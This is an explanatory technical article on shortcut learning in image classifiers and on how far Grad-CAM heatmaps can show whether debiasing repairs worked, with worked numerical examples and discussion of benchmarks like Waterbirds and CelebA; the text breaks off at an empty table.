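# Using Grad-CAM Maps to Check Whether a Debiased or Patched Image Classifier Still Relies on Bias Regions

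## Shortcuts, debiasing and what a heatmap is asked to show

Grad-CAM draws a heatmap over an image. The bright areas mark the regions that raised a neural network's score for a chosen class. Researchers who try to stop image classifiers from relying on irrelevant cues often present these heatmaps as evidence that a repair worked, with the bright area covering the background before the repair and the object afterwards. Some compare the heatmaps of two separate networks and, if they match, argue that both networks rely on the same cue. Judging this evidence requires knowing what the fault is, how researchers measure it, and what each repair changes in the network.

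An image classifier takes in an image's pixels and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Training adjusts the network's weights until the highest score usually falls on the right label. Any cue that predicts the label in the training data helps with this, and it is called a shortcut if it is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises cows on grassland but fails when the cow stands on a beach. It also describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

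An ordinary test set does not expose this, because it comes from the same source as the training data and carries the same coincidences. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A simple network sorted new images of this kind easily, but could only guess once the stars and moons swapped positions. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would all have passed the ordinary test. Several research communities study this fault under separate names, such as "spurious correlation", "simplicity bias" and "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic). Delzer and Bender (2026) complain about this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

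### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most work on heatmaps and debiasing uses datasets with a shortcut that is known in advance. The best known of these datasets is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean and lake) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). The task is to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often over both. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that some of the bird labels are wrong, though they use the uncorrected labels for their own results.

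The bias attribute here, the property that the shortcut relies on, is the background type. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an attribute as a yes-or-no function of the image. The paper calls an attribute intrinsic to a class if it defines membership of that class, and a bias attribute if it correlates with the class without being intrinsic to it. The bias region is the part of the image where the bias attribute is visible, which in Waterbirds is everything outside the bird's outline. A bias-conflicting image is one that breaks the usual link between the bias attribute and the class, such as a landbird over water.

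CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, is a less artificial case. The usual task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the bias attribute because few of the blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues count 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. Gender has no clear outline in a portrait, so the bias region is much harder to draw in CelebA than in Waterbirds.

### Measuring the damage by group

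Crossing the two bird types with the two backgrounds gives four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists the training counts below, but the accuracies are invented to show how the measures work.

| Group | Follows the usual link? | Training images | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | yes | 3,498 | 99% |
| Landbird over water | no | 184 | 79% |
| Waterbird over land | no | 56 | 60% |
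| Waterbird over water | yes | 1,057 | 95% |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, so here it is 60%. The bias gap asks how much accuracy changes when the bias attribute changes and the bird does not. Zhang, Lu and Sang (2024), in *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*, who call it "Equalodds", take the absolute difference between the two backgrounds for each class and average over the classes:

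bias gap = ½ × ( |99 − 79| + |60 − 95| ) = ½ × (20 + 35) = 27.5 percentage points.

Average accuracy shows almost none of this. The invented model scores 96.9% when each group is weighted by its share of the training set, as in the averages Sagawa and colleagues report. With the same weighting, a rule that used only the background would score 95%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero and a bias gap of 100 points.

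The two measures can also disagree. A classifier that is right 60% of the time in all four groups has a bias gap of zero, because the background doesn't affect how often it is right, but its worst-group accuracy is the same as the invented model's. If a paper reports only a smaller gap, the gap may have shrunk because the model got worse on the easy groups.

Real classifiers behave much like the invented one. Sagawa and colleagues found that classifiers with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

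### Three ways to reduce a shortcut

Debiasing means making a classifier rely less on a shortcut. The most thorough way is to retrain the whole network under a different objective. Standard training minimises the average error, whereas Sagawa and colleagues minimise the error of the worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's error is high, so it needs a group label for every training image. On its own, this did not help on CelebA because the network was large enough to fit every training image almost perfectly, which left no group with a high training error to prioritise. Worst-group accuracy on new images stayed at 41.1%. The method worked once they also kept the network from fitting the training set so closely, either by strongly penalising large network weights or by stopping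 training early. In their final comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by two to four points.

Another repair takes much less computation because it changes only the last layer of the network. The early layers of a classifier turn pixels into numerical features, and the last layer weighs these features to produce class scores. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replace the last layer of an ordinarily trained network with one fitted on a small set in which all groups are equally common. They expected this to work because a network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network had therefore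 learned to recognise the birds but was giving the scenery too much weight. Even a network trained without any bias-conflicting images improved from 38.4% to 94% on grey backgrounds. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9% on Waterbirds, slightly above group DRO, and to 88.3% on CelebA. Hill and colleagues later traced most of the benefit to the balance of the groups in the new data, since retraining the last layer on data with the same imbalance as the training set brought no improvement.

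The third repair leaves the classifier unchanged. It suits a deployed model, a trained classifier already in use, whose weights the people doing the repair may be unable to see or alter. Zhang and colleagues train a second, smaller network, which they call a patch model, to reproduce the part of the deployed model's response that comes from the bias attribute. They then subtract the logarithm of the patch model's output from the logarithm of the deployed model's output. If water in the background raises the score for "waterbird", the subtraction removes that increase. Because the deployed model keeps its weights, its own heatmap for a given image and class is identical before and after the repair, and only a heatmap of the combined output could show a change.

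None of these procedures is guaranteed to work, and some attempts make the classifier worse. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports tests on UrbanCars, a benchmark of car images with two built-in shortcuts, using features from a frozen pretrained network. A simple classifier on the original features reached a worst-group accuracy of 38.71%. Worst-group accuracy fell to between 3% and 11% when the features were debiased with each of three methods that use a language model to specify the bias attributes, and overall accuracy also fell.

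A network can also score well while still encoding the bias attribute. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) took a CelebA model that group DRO had brought to a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, froze everything below the last layer, and trained a new last layer on the original biased data. Worst-group accuracy dropped to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% obtained with an ordinary network's features. A separate classifier predicted gender from the frozen features with 92.5% accuracy. Deng and colleagues note that neither number proves the repaired model was using gender in its own decisions. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) go further in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, concluding that a model with a retrained last layer can improve on its worst group and remain susceptible to the shortcut.

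### Why people want a picture

Group accuracy can show that a model does poorly on a group, but not which part of the image is responsible. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible reasons for a poor score on landbirds over water. The network might rely on the whole watery background, on one object in it, such as a ship, or correctly on the bird, but fail because the landbirds that appear over water happen to be in flight and look small. In the last case the model has no background shortcut, so a repair aimed at the background would not help. The paper's measurements suggest that causes other than a background shortcut do lower accuracy. When networks were trained on a version of Waterbirds with no link between bird and background, worst-group accuracy was still only 81%, compared with 21% when the link was perfect. A worst-group accuracy of, say, 75%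 is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut unless one knows what the same network would score without one.

There are also practical reasons to use heatmaps. Measuring group accuracy requires someone to identify and label the bias attribute, and Delzer and Bender found that this dependence on group labels hinders many correction methods in practice. It also requires enough bias-conflicting images for a reliable estimate. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, according to Vitry and colleagues, so a single photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a point, and an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of almost four points. A heatmap needs no group labels and can be drawn for a single image. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) write in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision* that auditors turn to such maps because testing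 on changed data can reveal a disparity between groups without showing where in the image it comes from.

### Three questions in one picture

When a paper prints a map with a bright background, readers tend to take it as an answer to several questions at once. At least three need separating:

- Is the map bright on the bias region?
- Does the network's output depend on that region?
- Do two models depend on the same feature there?

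Brightness on the bias region is a property of the map, and one can check it by eye or by measuring the map's overlap with an outline of the region. Many authors describe this brightness as "attention" and say, for example, that the model "attends to" the water. In this literature the word usually means only that an area of the map is bright. Serianni and colleagues, for example, call their Grad-CAM heatmaps attention maps. The word does not refer to the attention layers of a transformer, a type of network in which each part of the input draws on the other parts with learned weights.

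Asking whether a classifier still relies on a bias region also assumes that the shortcut occupies a particular region of the image. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs in which each class tended to have its own JPEG compression setting. As they strengthened this link, the networks did worse on the original test images and better on images with matching compression. Compression leaves traces across the whole image, mostly invisible to people, so there is no bias region for a map to highlight. Achara and colleagues similarly argue that shortcuts tied to demographic attributes can be too diffuse to pin to one area.

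Finding out whether a network's output depends on a region takes an intervention, a test that changes part of the image or of the network and measures how the output changes. Kirichenko and colleagues ran such a test, without a heatmap, by using grey backgrounds. Removing the scenery raised worst-group accuracy by about twenty points, so the scenery had been changing the network's answers. A heatmap is faithful to the extent that it shows what the output depends on. Faithfulness should be tested for each method and network because it can't be inferred from the map's brightness.

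Even a faithful map doesn't show whether two models depend on the same feature. It gives a location, but Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that it carries no information about shape, colour or texture, so two attributes in the same place look alike. If one network responds to the blue of the sea and another to the pattern of the waves, both maps would be bright over the water. Turning the water grey would change the first network's prediction but might not change the second's.

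## How Grad-CAM computes a map

Grad-CAM takes a trained classifier, one image and one class and, without changing the network, returns a small grid of numbers, which software then stretches over the image as a heatmap. Each number combines how strongly the network's features respond at that location with how much those features raise the class score. The user must choose several details of the calculation, and some of these choices can move the bright area from a bird to the water behind it, even when the network stays the same.

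### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM is based on a simpler method for convolutional networks. A convolutional network passes an image through layers, each of which slides small filters across the output of the layer before. Each filter produces a feature map (also called a channel), a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. The grids get coarser from layer to layer but keep the arrangement of the image, so the top-left cell of a late feature map still describes the top left of the image.

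*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) used networks with only two steps between the last feature maps and the class scores. First, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a class weight and adds up the results. Because both steps consist of sums and multiplications, one can get the same score by multiplying each whole feature map by its class weight, adding the weighted maps cell by cell, and averaging at the end. The grid just before that final averaging is the class activation map, which divides the class score exactly among the locations in the image. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

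Class activation mapping only works for networks built this way. To use it on others, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the layers in between and train the network further, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two points. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by replacing the class weight with a gradient, which can be computed for almost any convolutional network. Grad-CAM became the standard choice. Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, counted 31,032 citations for it by July 2025, against 13,409 for class activation mapping.

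### The calculation

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps of one late convolutional layer and the score of the chosen class.
2. Work backwards from the score to find its gradient with respect to every number in those feature maps, meaning how fast the score would change if that number rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
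4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
5. Set negative cells to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

As formulas, the third step is

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

and the fourth and fifth are

Lᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ ).

Here yᶜ is the score of class c, Aᵏ is the feature map of channel k, and Aᵏᵢⱼ is its value in row i and column j. The gradient of the score with respect to that value is ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. αₖᶜ is the weight of channel k for class c, and Lᶜ is the map. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero.

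Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. They tested it by drawing a box around the brightest area of each map and counting how often the box or the predicted class was wrong. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it, which supports using the ReLU to find objects. It is less clearly useful for finding shortcuts, because it also removes any background that lowers the right class's score from that class's map.

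Grad-CAM needs one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) reports that Grad-CAM took 30 minutes on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while the gradient-free method Score-CAM took over 32 hours. The backward pass requires access to the network's internals.

### A worked example

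Suppose the last convolutional layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, and the image shows a bird at the top left and water at the bottom right. Channel 1 responds to the bird, with a value of 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 responds to the water, with a value of 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The network averages each channel and applies a linear layer, whose weights for "waterbird" are 1 for channel 1 and 3 for channel 2.

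The averages are 4/4 = 1 and 2/4 = 0.5, so the score is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Raising any single cell of channel 1 by one unit would raise that channel's average by a quarter, and the score by a quarter too. The gradient is therefore 0.25 in all four cells, which makes α₁ = 0.25. By the same reasoning α₂ = 3/4 = 0.75. The map is then

- 0.25 × 4 = 1 on the bird,
- 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 on the water,
- 0 in the other two cells.

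The cells add up to the class score of 2.5, and 60% of that score comes from the water. If the linear layer also adds a constant to the score, the map does not include it. Class activation mapping, which multiplies the feature maps directly by the class weights, would give 4 and 6. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that for networks of this kind, the two methods differ only by the factor Z, here 4, which the final rescaling removes.

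Suppose someone retrains the last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, and the "waterbird" weight on channel 2 drops from 3 to 0.2. The value on the water falls to 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, the bird stays at 1, and the score becomes 1.1. The water's share of the score falls from 60% to 9%. The feature maps are unchanged, so the network detects the water as strongly as before. The Grad-CAM map changes because the score now depends less on the water.

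### Which class, and which score

Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class. Suppose the bird in the example is a landbird, so the image is bias-conflicting, and the weights for "landbird" are 2 and −1. The "landbird" score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the network wrongly predicts "waterbird". Before the ReLU, the "landbird" map is 2 on the bird and −0.5 on the water, and the ReLU sets the −0.5 to zero. The map for the true class is therefore bright only on the bird, while the map for the predicted class is brightest on the water. A paper that showed only the true-class map would make the network appear not to use the shortcut, even though the shortcut caused this error.

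According to Cai, many evaluations compute the map for the true class, or use only images that the network classifies correctly. Cai argues for using the predicted class, because a map should also help explain mistakes. In Cai's example, a ResNet-18 network mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the "hammerhead" map covered only the shark's tail.

The map doesn't show how much probability the network assigns to the class. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, imperceptibly to people, until a network classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the "boxer" map still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness to tampering. For anyone checking a repaired model, it also means that a sensible-looking map can belong to a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

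Another choice is whether to take the gradient of the score or of the probability. A step called softmax turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one, so a class becomes more probable only if its score rises relative to the others. Grad-CAM as published uses the score before softmax, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found implementations that use the probability. Cai derives how the two maps are related. If Eᶜ is the score map of class c before the ReLU, and pᶜ is the probability of that class, then

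probability map of c = pᶜ Σₖ pᵏ (Eᶜ − Eᵏ), where k now runs over the other classes.

In the bird example, the probabilities are 73% for "waterbird" and 27% for "landbird". Subtracting the "landbird" map from the "waterbird" map gives 1 − 2 = −1 on the bird and 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 on the water. Multiplying by 0.73 × 0.27 gives about −0.2 and 0.39, and the ReLU keeps only the water. This map and the original "waterbird" map are both correct. The bird adds 1 to the "waterbird" score but 2 to the "landbird" score, so it makes "waterbird" less probable.

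Cai shows the same effect in a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer. The score map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not. However, the probability map's values shrink towards zero when the network is nearly certain. When ResNet-18 classified an image as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the probability map did not highlight the animal at all. To fix this, Cai takes the gradient of the score plus the logarithm of the probability.

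Lerma and Lucas raise a more serious problem with score maps. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount varies from image to image, but it can change the score map completely. In the example, subtracting 3 from both classes' weights on channel 2 gives "waterbird" weights of 1 and 0 and "landbird" weights of 2 and −4. For any image, both scores move by the same amount, so the network's probabilities and worst-group accuracy stay the same. The probability map also stays the same, but the "waterbird" score map now shows nothing on the water.

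Lerma and Lucas prove that this can happen but don't measure how often training produces it. They generally prefer probabilities but concede that Grad-CAM may work better with scores because of the vanishing values. With only two classes, a simple precaution is to look at the score maps of both classes before the ReLU. In the altered network, the water would have a large negative value in the "landbird" map.

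Classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person in CelebA has blond hair, often output a single score that is positive for yes and negative for no. Ordinary Grad-CAM shows only the evidence for yes, because the ReLU removes evidence for no. Serianni and colleagues therefore take the gradient of the score's absolute value, which reverses the gradient's sign when the answer is no. They justify this by noting that the negative of the score plays the same role for "no" as the score does for "yes".

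A single score also behaves like the difference between two class scores. If the bird classifier had one output for "waterbird rather than landbird", its weights would be 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 + 1 = 4, and its map would be 0 on the bird and 2 on the water, which matches the probability map after rescaling. Two classifiers that give identical probabilities can therefore have different published maps just because one has two outputs and the other has one.

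### Layer and grid size

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one because they expect its features to represent whole objects or their parts while keeping information about where these are. In two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, maps computed from progressively earlier layers located the object less and less well. In a 200-layer network, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, but the maps changed more where the layers' dimensions changed.

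The last layer has another advantage if global average pooling comes straight after it. All the gradients within a channel are then equal, as in the worked example, so averaging them loses no information. In other positions, the gradients can differ from cell to cell. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) points out that a single weight for the whole channel may then brighten places that the rest of the network does not use. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying gradients and features cell by cell.

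Late layers have coarse grids. Many ResNets, which are common in work on Waterbirds, reduce an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the heatmap is made from only 49 numbers. The smooth contours in published figures come from interpolation, which fills in values between the cells. A bird 100 pixels long and 60 pixels high covers about six cells, most of which are likely to include some background. A map this coarse can separate a bird from the far side of a lake, but hardly from the water touching it. Each cell's value also depends on an area of the image wider than its own square.

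A finer grid seems to improve localisation. Zhou and colleagues removed late layers from GoogLeNet to get a grid of 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7, added one new layer and trained the network further. Localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the altered network was slightly worse at classification. An image counted as correct if any of five guesses had the right class and a well-placed box. Even a 14 by 14 grid is too coarse for some objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues used such maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the results left out thin bicycles.

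Measuring the overlap between a map and a bias region requires them to be the same size. Serianni and colleagues shrink the outline of the bird to the map's grid. Enlarging the map to the size of the image instead would count interpolated values as measurements.

### Rescaling

Before displaying a map, most software subtracts the map's lowest value from every cell and divides the result by the difference between the map's highest and lowest values. The brightest cell therefore becomes 1 even if the evidence was weak. The table applies this to the worked example's "waterbird" map, where the lowest value is always 0.

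| Weights for the two channels | Class score | Bird, water before rescaling | Bird, water after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (original) | 2.5 | 1, 1.5 | 0.67, 1 |
| 1 and 0.2 (last layer retrained) | 1.1 | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 (both cut to a tenth) | 0.25 | 0.1, 0.15 | 0.67, 1 |

After the last layer is retrained, the bird looks 50% brighter, although its contribution to the score has not changed. A reader could easily conclude that the network now makes more use of the bird. The map in the bottom row is identical to the original, even though all the evidence for the class is ten times weaker.

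Rescaling discards a map's highest raw value, which can be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues drew maps for a network's five most probable classes and rejected a class if the highest value in its map fell below a threshold. In a test that scored both the rejections and the position of the brightest point, Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time, against 60.30% for a rival method. Such a test would be impossible with rescaled maps because they all peak at 1. Printing the highest raw value beside each map would preserve this information, but it would not make two different networks fully comparable because their scores may have different ranges.

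### Vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a small feedforward network that processes every token separately. Many models add a class token, which does not correspond to any patch, and compute the class scores from its final state alone.

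*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a common way to adapt heatmap methods to ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. The model splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a token, and adds a class token. The adaptation discards the class token, arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, and treats each of the 768 numbers in a token as a channel. Grad-CAM's formula can then be used unchanged.

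How well Grad-CAM works on a transformer depends on how the model computes its scores. Some transformers average the patch tokens and apply a linear layer, like the network in the worked example. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) shows that class activation mapping applies directly to these models. In a model that computes its scores from the class token, the patch tokens output by the last block don't affect the scores, so their gradients and the resulting channel weights are zero. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that last-layer maps weighted this way can be nearly blank.

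Users can get round this by going back to an earlier block. They can also compute the channel weights from the gradient at the class token and apply them to the patch tokens, which assumes that a channel has the same meaning in both. Neither solution is standard. Wall and colleagues list six places within a block that could stand in for the feature maps:

- the tokens on their way into the attention layer,
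- the attention weights themselves,
- the output of each attention head (one of several parallel units in the layer),
- the tokens on their way into the feedforward network,
- the output of that network,
- the output of the whole block.

With the twelve blocks of ViT-B/16 and the two ways of weighting, that makes 144 possible maps for one image and one class. Wall and colleagues drew them for a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps were bright on the dog, others were bright on its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the dog. Blocks in the middle of the network often gave more plausible maps than the last block. An author could therefore make the same transformer appear to rely on either the object or the background by trying several settings and printing the most convincing map.

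Attention also makes the map harder to interpret, because it mixes information between tokens in every block. By the later blocks, a token that began as a patch of water may carry substantial information about the bird, but arranging the tokens in a grid still places it over the water. A bright patch is therefore weaker evidence that the classifier relies on that patch than it would be in a convolutional network, where information spreads only between neighbouring cells.

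Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, drawn from a few large conferences and one journal. Only 26 justified their adaptation or named an earlier one that they followed, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Those 26 papers used 13 different adaptations, and the most popular was the basis for eight other papers. Wall and colleagues don't recommend any one version as correct, but they ask authors to state the block, the place within it, the weighting and the treatment of the class token. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether a difference between two transformer maps comes from the models or from the settings.

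## Comparing maps before and after debiasing

The paper that introduced Grad-CAM used it to check a repaired classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, found from its maps that it seemed to rely on gender, changed the training data and drew the maps again. Many later papers on debiasing make the same before-and-after comparison, often with a few images. Some researchers turn the maps into scores. Others train the network to produce better maps, which makes the maps harder to use as evidence.

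### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network on the top 250 image search results for each profession. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Its Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hair, and it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. On such images, a rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right 85.5% of the time.

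The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% on what they describe as a more balanced test set. They don't make clear whether the first network's 82% was measured on the same test set. If it wasn't, some of the eight-point gain may come from the different test images.

The published maps cover three photographs. In one, both networks correctly recognised a nurse, but the first network's map was bright on the face and the retrained network's on the short sleeves. In each of the other two, the first network mistook a doctor for a nurse, and its maps were bright on the face and hair. The retrained network recognised both doctors, and its maps were bright on the white coat and stethoscope.

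The maps were most useful before the repair, because they gave the researchers a reason to count the men and women in the training images. They add little to the accuracy figures as evidence that the repair worked. Three photographs can't show how often the bright area moved. Short sleeves could also be a new shortcut, since doctors wear them too. Accuracy for each combination of profession and gender would have been a more direct check, but the paper gives only overall figures.

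*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) tried to quantify the bias shown in such maps, again with doctors and nurses. It labeled each map as showing bias or not and computed several measures from the counts, such as the share of biased-looking maps that came with a wrong prediction. It then compared these measures with the accuracy gap between men and women. One measure greatly overestimated the bias of the unbiased network when the maps were imperfect.

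### What a few pictures can show

Serianni and colleagues note that debiasing papers often use heatmaps as qualitative evidence. A typical example is *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which introduces ETF-Debias, a training method designed to keep a network from learning a shortcut. During training, the last layer receives the features that the network computes from each image, along with a fixed list of numbers that identifies the image's bias attribute. The last layer can use these numbers for the shortcut, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. At test time, zeros replace the numbers.

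The accuracy results are strong. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on unbiased test sets when 5% of the training images were bias-conflicting.

| Dataset | Bias attribute | Standard training | ETF-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | type of image corruption | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| Dogs & Cats | colour of the animal | 76.6% | 92.2% |
| BFFHQ (portraits) | gender | 78.9% | 94.0% |

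Wang and colleagues also show class activation maps for a few bias-conflicting images from each dataset and conclude that the method has "significantly rectified" the network's attention. In the corrupted photographs, for instance, the bright area moves to the object. But none of these three bias attributes has a region of its own. The corruption covers the whole image, including the object, so a network could still recognise the type of corruption from the object's pixels and produce the same map. The colour of a dog is visible only on the dog. In a portrait, signs of gender are spread over the face, which the network also needs for its task. The accuracy figures are good evidence that the networks rely less on these attributes, but the maps could look the same even if the networks relied on them as much as before.

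Even when the bias attribute has its own region, readers can't judge a few example maps without knowing how they were chosen. Suppose a repair has no overall effect on the maps, but retraining shifts them at random. In 10% of images the bright area moves from the background to the object, and in another 10% it moves the other way. A test set of 1,000 images then contains about 100 apparent improvements, from which someone could easily pick three for a figure.

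Choosing the images at random would remove this problem, but three would still be too few. If the map improves in all three, we can be 95% confident only that it improves in at least 37% of images. With 20 improvements out of 20, this lower bound rises to 86%. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence by plotting a score for individual images under the ordinary network and under its own. The score improved for most images, stayed about the same for some and got slightly worse for a few.

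People also find it hard to judge a network from its maps. Selvaraju and colleagues got an encouraging result with a finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM. They showed 54 crowd workers the maps of two networks on images that both had classified correctly, and on average the workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested people on an actual shortcut, using three other heatmap methods. Participants rated how willing they were to recommend a normal network and one that relied on the background. With two of the methods, the median rating was 4 for the normal network and 2 for the faulty one, but with the third it was 3 for both. Some participants still recommended the faulty network.

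### Turning maps into scores

A score can cover every image in a test set, so nobody has to choose examples. The simplest score is the map's brightness inside an outline divided by its brightness over the whole image. Alshami and colleagues call this the Energy Pointing Game and use the outline of the object. In Waterbirds, the remaining share is on the background. In the earlier worked example, that background share is the water's share of the score, which fell from 60% to 9%.

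The usual rescaling can distort this score because it subtracts the map's lowest value from every cell. Dividing the whole map by its highest value does not affect the score. If a map has 3 on the bird and 2 in each of three other cells, the bird's share is 3/9, or 33%. Subtracting 2 everywhere leaves 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, which raises the share to 100%.

Another approach is to keep only the brightest part of the map and measure its overlap with the region, usually by intersection over union, which is the area in both shapes divided by the area in at least one. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) applied this measure to a CelebA blond-hair classifier trained in the standard way. They rescaled each Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1, kept everything at or above 0.7, and compared the result with outlines of the hair and face that a segmentation model had drawn from text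 prompts. In bias-conflicting images, the maps overlapped significantly more with the face, which they treat as the bias region for gender. That choice is debatable, because hair length and style also indicate gender.

Marani and colleagues chose the 0.7 cut by looking at the maps. In the worked example, the rescaled "waterbird" map is 0.67 on the bird and 1 on the water. A cut at 0.7 keeps only the water, so the overlap with the bird is zero. A cut at 0.6 keeps both cells and raises the overlap to one half, although the network and its map are unchanged. A paper that uses a cut should therefore report the overlap for several values, particularly if its authors chose the cut after seeing the maps.

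Serianni and colleagues wanted a score that needs no cut and that can also compare two heatmaps with each other. Their measure, Attention-IoU, first divides each map by its total, so that its cells add up to 1. If m₁ and m₂ are the resulting values of the two maps in a given cell, the score is

Attention-IoU = Σ m₁m₂ / Σ ((m₁ + m₂)/2)²,

where both sums run over all the cells. The top line is large when the maps are bright in the same places, and the bottom line plays the role of the union. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no shared cells score 0.

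For example, consider a strip of four cells with the maps (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Only the second cell is bright in both, so the numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average of the two maps is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and the squares of its values add up to 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.375. The score is therefore 0.25/0.375 ≈ 0.67. Ordinary intersection over union would be one third, because the maps share one of the three cells they cover. Readers used to the ordinary measure will therefore tend to overestimate how well two maps match.

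Serianni and colleagues use the formula to compute two scores. The mask score compares the map for a class with the outline of a region, such as the bird. The heatmap score compares the maps one network produces for two attributes, such as blond hair and gender, and needs no outline.

### Attention-IoU on Waterbirds

To test the mask score, Serianni and colleagues built versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the training birds appeared over their usual background. Bird and background are unrelated at 50%, and the training set has no bias-conflicting images at 100%. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks on each version and computed the scores on a balanced test set.

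| Share of birds over their usual background | Score for the bird | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
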